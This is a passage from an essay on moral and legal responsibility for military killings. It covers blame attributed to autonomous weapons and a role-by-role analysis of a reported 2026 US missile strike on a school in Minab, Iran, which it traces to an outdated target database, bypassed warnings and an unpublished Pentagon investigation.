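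Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more morally responsible than the robot, by 0.89 standard deviations overall (0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany). But they did not find it absurd to blame a machine, although Sparrow had expected that people would. Their average rating of the robot's moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan.

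Participants blamed the general more when he sent the robot than when he sent Woods, by 0.65 standard deviations, and the difference was similar in all three countries. This is contrary to Kneer and Christen's statement that people "partially exculpate" humans who work with autonomous systems, though the general did get less blame for sending the robot than Woods got for dropping the bomb himself. The average blame for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, so participants seem to have moved some of the blame from the pilot to the general.

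Participants who thought nobody was responsible could have given low ratings to both the robot and the general, but on average participants did not do so. The experiment does not show that they were right. Telling them that the robot made its own decisions may have encouraged them to blame it, and Kneer and Christen did not ask about programmers. The three countries studied are also all rich democracies.

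The results are better evidence of a practical danger Danaher had predicted, that people who want to blame somebody for an atrocity may pick the wrong target. They might condemn a general who took every reasonable precaution, or blame the robot and let a careless general off lightly. A manufacturer could encourage the second mistake by giving its weapon a name and a voice and describing each failure as the weapon's decision.

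### When a person approves the strike

Sparrow thought requiring human approval would avoid his problem for a while. He expected armies to abandon the requirement eventually, because fighting would become too fast for people and enemies would jam the links between weapons and their operators. He also thought a version of the problem could arise even with a human in the loop. He described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark other aircraft as friendly or hostile. If an icon is wrong and she shoots down a friendly plane, can we still hold her responsible?

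Her decision helped to cause the deaths and nobody forced her to fire, so whether she is to blame depends on what she could have known. Like any operator, she is to blame if she ignored a warning that she had time to heed, but much less so if she had no time to check. If the icons had an excellent record, the designers and commanders had done their work well, and waiting would probably have got her killed, then nobody is to blame. This is not a responsibility gap in the troubling sense, because nobody seems to deserve blame. Sparrow himself accepts such accidents as inevitable in war.

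Sometimes, though, a death seems to result from carelessness even though no one person's carelessness seems serious enough to explain it. Imagine that five people must each check a target, and any one of the checks would reveal that it is a dormitory. Each skips hers because she trusts the other four. All five are to blame for the resulting deaths, because each knew what her check was for and, like the two supervisors who could each have stopped an attack alone, could have saved everyone in the building.

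A real gap is more plausible if none of them did anything wrong. Perhaps each was trained to treat her check as only a backup, to do when time allowed. Each instruction was sensible when somebody wrote it, the writers retired years ago, and nobody has since had reason to compare the five documents. The air force as a whole seems negligent, but it is hard to find a negligent person in it. Himmelreich notes that philosophers have found similar gaps in the actions of groups, and that some respond by holding the group itself responsible.

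Such a responsibility gap should not last long. Once an inquiry has compared the documents, the commanders know about the flaw, and if they leave it in place, the next deaths will be their fault. So if an air force keeps reporting tragic accidents of the same kind, someone is probably responsible for them.

Matthias gives another reason to doubt that adding a human will always help. He argues that a person cannot really supervise a machine that has much better information than she does or works too fast for her to follow. Her approval is then recorded, but she has contributed little judgement to the decision.

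A human in the loop may be least able to close the gap in explanation. In *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish the difficulty of finding someone to blame from the difficulty of explaining why something happened. Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to both an explanation and someone to blame. If an operator approved a strike because her screen showed "87 per cent", and nobody can say what the figure was based on, the army can tell a widow who approved the strike that killed her husband but not why he was a target. The army could at least make operators write down their own reason for each approval before the weapon fires, which would give an operator who cannot think of one good grounds to refuse.

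## The Minab school strike, role by role

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. People put the building on a target list, approved the strike and launched the missile, and nobody has suggested that an autonomous weapon chose the target. Responsibility should therefore be easier to assign than in Sparrow's case of an aircraft that decides for itself. But the analyst who reportedly noticed that the building was a school had no part in the decision to bomb it, and those who made the decision apparently never saw what the analyst had written.

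Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of the morning. At about 9:40, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on the way. The boy's father heard the explosions ten minutes later.

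The number of missiles is uncertain. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, describes three hits on the compound, the second on a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) says two missiles hit the school, and the Associated Press could not establish the number. The number matters because a pause between missiles might have given somebody a chance to call off the rest.

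Counts of the dead also differ. Minab's prosecutor gives 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media settled on a total of 168 soon after the strike. Higher figures are more doubtful. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes a figure of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. Airwars has identified 34 dead adults, so somebody has probably mistaken the earlier total of 168 for the number of children. The figure of at least 178 in Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) includes the victims of a second strike elsewhere.

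### Official findings and anonymous reports

The US government has said very little officially. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an investigation in March. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. In late June he still said "I don't think it was us", but in July he said it was possible that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces had been the cause.

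The other official finding came in September, when a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. Twenty-five senators repeated much of this account in a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), but they took it from the press and added "if accurate", so the letter does not independently confirm it. The central claim, that CENTCOM relied on an outdated record of the building, is fairly secure because several news organisations have reported it from their own sources. The claim that commanders bypassed warnings rests on three people who spoke to CNN.

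### From naval base to target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that a play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school's walls were blue and pink, and the school had had an online presence for years.

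The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the American military with intelligence on foreign forces, kept listing the building as part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the database at the centre of American targeting dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

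In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the pictures can't be the whole explanation. Apparently nobody preparing the strike looked at them closely or compared them with older ones.

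Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the weeks before the war, although it is unclear whether the school was one of them. According to CNN's sources, the system for developing targets displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was badly out of date and needed rechecking. They say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes.

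CENTCOM had at least two more chances to find the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has established whether CENTCOM used it. Human reviewers would also normally have looked over the targets one or two days before a US Navy ship launched the missiles.

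### What part Maven played

Many people first blamed artificial intelligence. The campaign relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and lets staff plan a strike on one screen. The campaign also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

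In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites sources, including former military officials, who say that the American military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. They say a fixed base would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades. They also argue that software would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can compare old and new images pixel by pixel and because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

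That argument explains where the mistake began. The building stopped being part of the base before Project Maven existed, so the software cannot have caused the original entry to go out of date, but it may have played a part afterwards. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* says that intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven, and that nobody necessarily reviews an entry again until a strike is under consideration. Just Security suggests that Maven may have passed on the old classification and made it look more trustworthy than it was.

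According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished Pentagon investigation blames overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery. This is compatible with what Albergotti's sources say. Staff could have relied too much on the software by assuming that someone had already checked any site on its screen, even though a person had put the site there.

The warnings complicate this. If they appeared in Maven, commanders rejected the one thing the software got right, much as the crew of the Vincennes reportedly rejected a correct identification. It would help to know whether Maven displayed the date of the entry, and whether dismissing a warning took more than a click.

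### The three conditions, applied

The naval base next door was a lawful target, and everyone involved could foresee that the strikes might kill sailors. The relevant question is whether they could also foresee that civilians might die. The entries below assume that the press accounts are accurate.

| Role | Causal condition | Awareness condition | Freedom condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | Unknown: was the analyst also supposed to tell the keepers of the database? | Unknown: did the analyst know that the tool had no link to the database? | Unknown: was there any other way to report the error? |
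| Keepers of the database | Met: the coordinates came from their entry | Met: old entries in a target database can obviously get civilians killed | Unknown: did they have the staff and authority to correct it? |
| Target developers | Met: they prepared the strike | Unknown: did they see the warnings or any recent images? | Unknown: could they hold a target back? |
| Those who reportedly bypassed the warnings | Met: a fresh check would probably have found the school | Met: they knew that the intelligence was old | Met: "expediency" implies a choice |
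| Approving commander | Met: no approval, no strike | Unknown: did anyone mention the warnings, or the lack of vetting? | Met: the decision was the commander's |
| Launch crew | Met: they fired the missiles | Not met, unless they had images of the site | Met: an order leaves a choice |

The analyst is the only person in the table known to have done something that might have saved the children. Whether the analyst should have done more depends on what the job allowed. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) has asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. If there were none, the analyst deserves credit and no blame. If there was a standard form for correcting the database and the analyst didn't bother to fill it in, that omission helped to cause the deaths.

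Kaine also writes that the Pentagon ignored the analyst's concerns, but people who had no means of seeing the analyst's note could not have ignored it. The duty to look fell on those who reviewed the site later. Some of the people who maintain the database may never have reached this entry because, according to the *New York Times*, the DIA has traditionally given Iran's missiles priority over its navy. They could foresee that some old entries would be wrong, but not which ones, and a shortage of staff may largely excuse them. A reviewer who opened this entry and renewed it without looking at a picture has a much weaker excuse.

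The target developers did not know that the building was a school, according to the unnamed official cited by the Associated Press. They would have learned this from an internet search. How much we should blame them for not searching depends on whether each had ten targets to prepare or several hundred, and on whether they were the ones who saw the warnings.

The case is strongest against the commanders who bypassed the warnings. The main reason to worry about old intelligence is that a building's use may have changed since it was gathered. That danger gave the commanders a reason to hold back, and it is how the children came to be killed. This weakens the reply that a warning about old intelligence is not a warning about a school.

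Striking a naval base in the first hours of a war can catch its boats before they disperse. That is a reason to hurry with the piers and boats, but a poor reason to take risks with a building on the edge of the site. The planners also had weeks to check their targets. The American military reportedly hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. If checking each one against a recent image took half an hour, checking them all would have taken about 1,500 hours, or one 50-hour week for 30 analysts. Checking only the entries with warnings would have taken less time.

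The table already covers the approving commander if he was one of the people who bypassed the warnings. If he was not, and nobody told him about the warnings, his ignorance could still be culpable, because a commander who knows that vetting is optional can ask whether anybody has done it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

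The launch crew resemble the gunner who shelled the farmer. They were causally close to the killing but had no apparent reason to doubt the target. The later missiles may be an exception. If anyone on the ship or at headquarters learned what the first missile had hit and could still have stopped the next, that person meets all three conditions for the deaths that followed.

### Knowledge that nobody put together

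One clerk might know that building 12 is a school, and another that it is on tomorrow's target list, without either having heard of the other. Anyone who knew both facts would see that the army was about to bomb a school, but nobody knows both. The problem is that the knowledge is split between people who may each have done nothing wrong with their part of it. This differs from the problem of many hands, where each person contributes a little to an outcome.

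American courts sometimes add such pieces of knowledge together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors to treat the bank as knowing whatever its employees knew between them. On that reasoning, the Pentagon knew that the building was a school. The rule makes sense for fining a bank, because it gives the bank a reason to make its employees share what they know. But it doesn't show that any employee is to blame, and it would be absurd to say that the launch crew knew about the school because an analyst had once written it down.

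The case for blaming nobody, rather than the institution or its leaders, would be that each person acted sensibly on the information available and had no reason to suspect a flaw in the system. That might have been true once, but by 2026 senior leaders could foresee that old database entries would get civilians killed, even though they couldn't foresee that it would happen in Minab. In 1999 the United States had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the auditors criticized the database.

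Some of them could have done little about it. The problem outlasted several defence secretaries, and some officials were trying to replace the database. An official who asked for the money and didn't get it is not to blame for the delay. Those who chose to begin a large bombing campaign with the old database are more to blame, because they could have compensated for its faults by checking the targets again. The faults don't excuse them for not checking, because they were known and were a reason to check.

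Hegseth's part is disputed. He cut back the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that was updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that American forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that everyone knew the lists were out of date and that the cuts stopped the updating. If Bryant is right, Hegseth removed one of the few safeguards against this kind of mistake, and he could foresee the danger. But even without the cuts, the office might not have updated the Minab listings by February 2026, so his causal contribution to these deaths is uncertain, though he can be blamed for the risk either way.

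Blaming the institution is useful because the Pentagon can pay compensation, connect its databases and apologise, which no single officer can do. Just Security describes the failure as systemic rather than individual, arguing that a military lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the error. That may well excuse the lawyer. But people decided how the system would work and, if CNN's sources are right, people overrode it, so a systemic failure can also be the fault of several individuals.

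### Precautions and criminal intent

The March analysis in Just Security separates the question of whether the strike broke the laws of war from the question of whether anyone committed a war crime. For the first question, it relies mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but many of its rules bind all states as custom. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The school was a fixed building whose new use was visible in public satellite images, so Just Security finds it hard to see how the planners could have met this standard. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (March 2026) also treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

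On the second question, Just Security doubts that a war crimes prosecution would succeed. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a working school. The article also says that commanders are liable only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the statute's test for civilian superiors. Military commanders can be liable if they should have known. The error makes little difference here, because without intent it would be hard to show that a commander's forces had committed a crime he could be liable for.

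Just Security prefers a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. Prosecutors would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently or wilfully failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. This test is much closer to the moral question than the Rome Statute's, but the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst or the defence secretary could not be charged with it.

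The UN mission took a harsher view in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident with a missile meant for the base.

A person can aim at a building without knowing what it is, just as Aristotle's Merope meant to attack the man in front of her without meaning to attack her son. So the mission's conclusion about the aim is consistent with the account of a mistaken database entry. The mission's case for a crime seems to depend more on two other findings. Crust News reports that the mission found the school "clearly identifiable" and found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". These findings seem to describe recklessness, which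 is hard to fit into the wording of the Rome Statute. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also much lower than the one a criminal court would apply. The State Department said that it did not find the mission's report credible.

In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) used *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* to revisit whether the strike violated the laws of war, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* to address accountability. Far more evidence was public by then than in March. The 2019 note and the reported warnings considerably strengthen the case on precautions, since they suggest that the planners could have checked the building and that their own system had prompted them to. They are weaker evidence of intent. A commander who knows that his intelligence is old knows that he might be bombing civilians, which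 supports a charge of recklessness but does not show that he knew he was bombing a school or wanted to.

### The unpublished investigation

CENTCOM has had the investigators' findings since April. A general from outside the command led the inquiry, and according to Michigan Public (2026), investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Those interviews could fill in most of the unknown entries in the table. By comparison, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

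Cohen reports that the military also failed to order the last stage of its standard damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the intelligence about a strike. An American official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Another source said that both could have gone ahead at the same time. Cohen's sources also said that CENTCOM had allowed only a handful of officers to know what investigators learned.

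On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

There may be good reasons to keep parts of the report secret, such as protecting intelligence sources, but keeping its lessons from other American officers is much harder to justify. Cohen's sources said the interviews contained information that could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran to avoid similar mistakes. If that is true, and another old entry in the database led to more civilian deaths after April, the people who restricted the findings would share responsibility for those deaths. They could not claim that only others in the organisation had the relevant knowledge, because they had it themselves and decided who else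 could see it.
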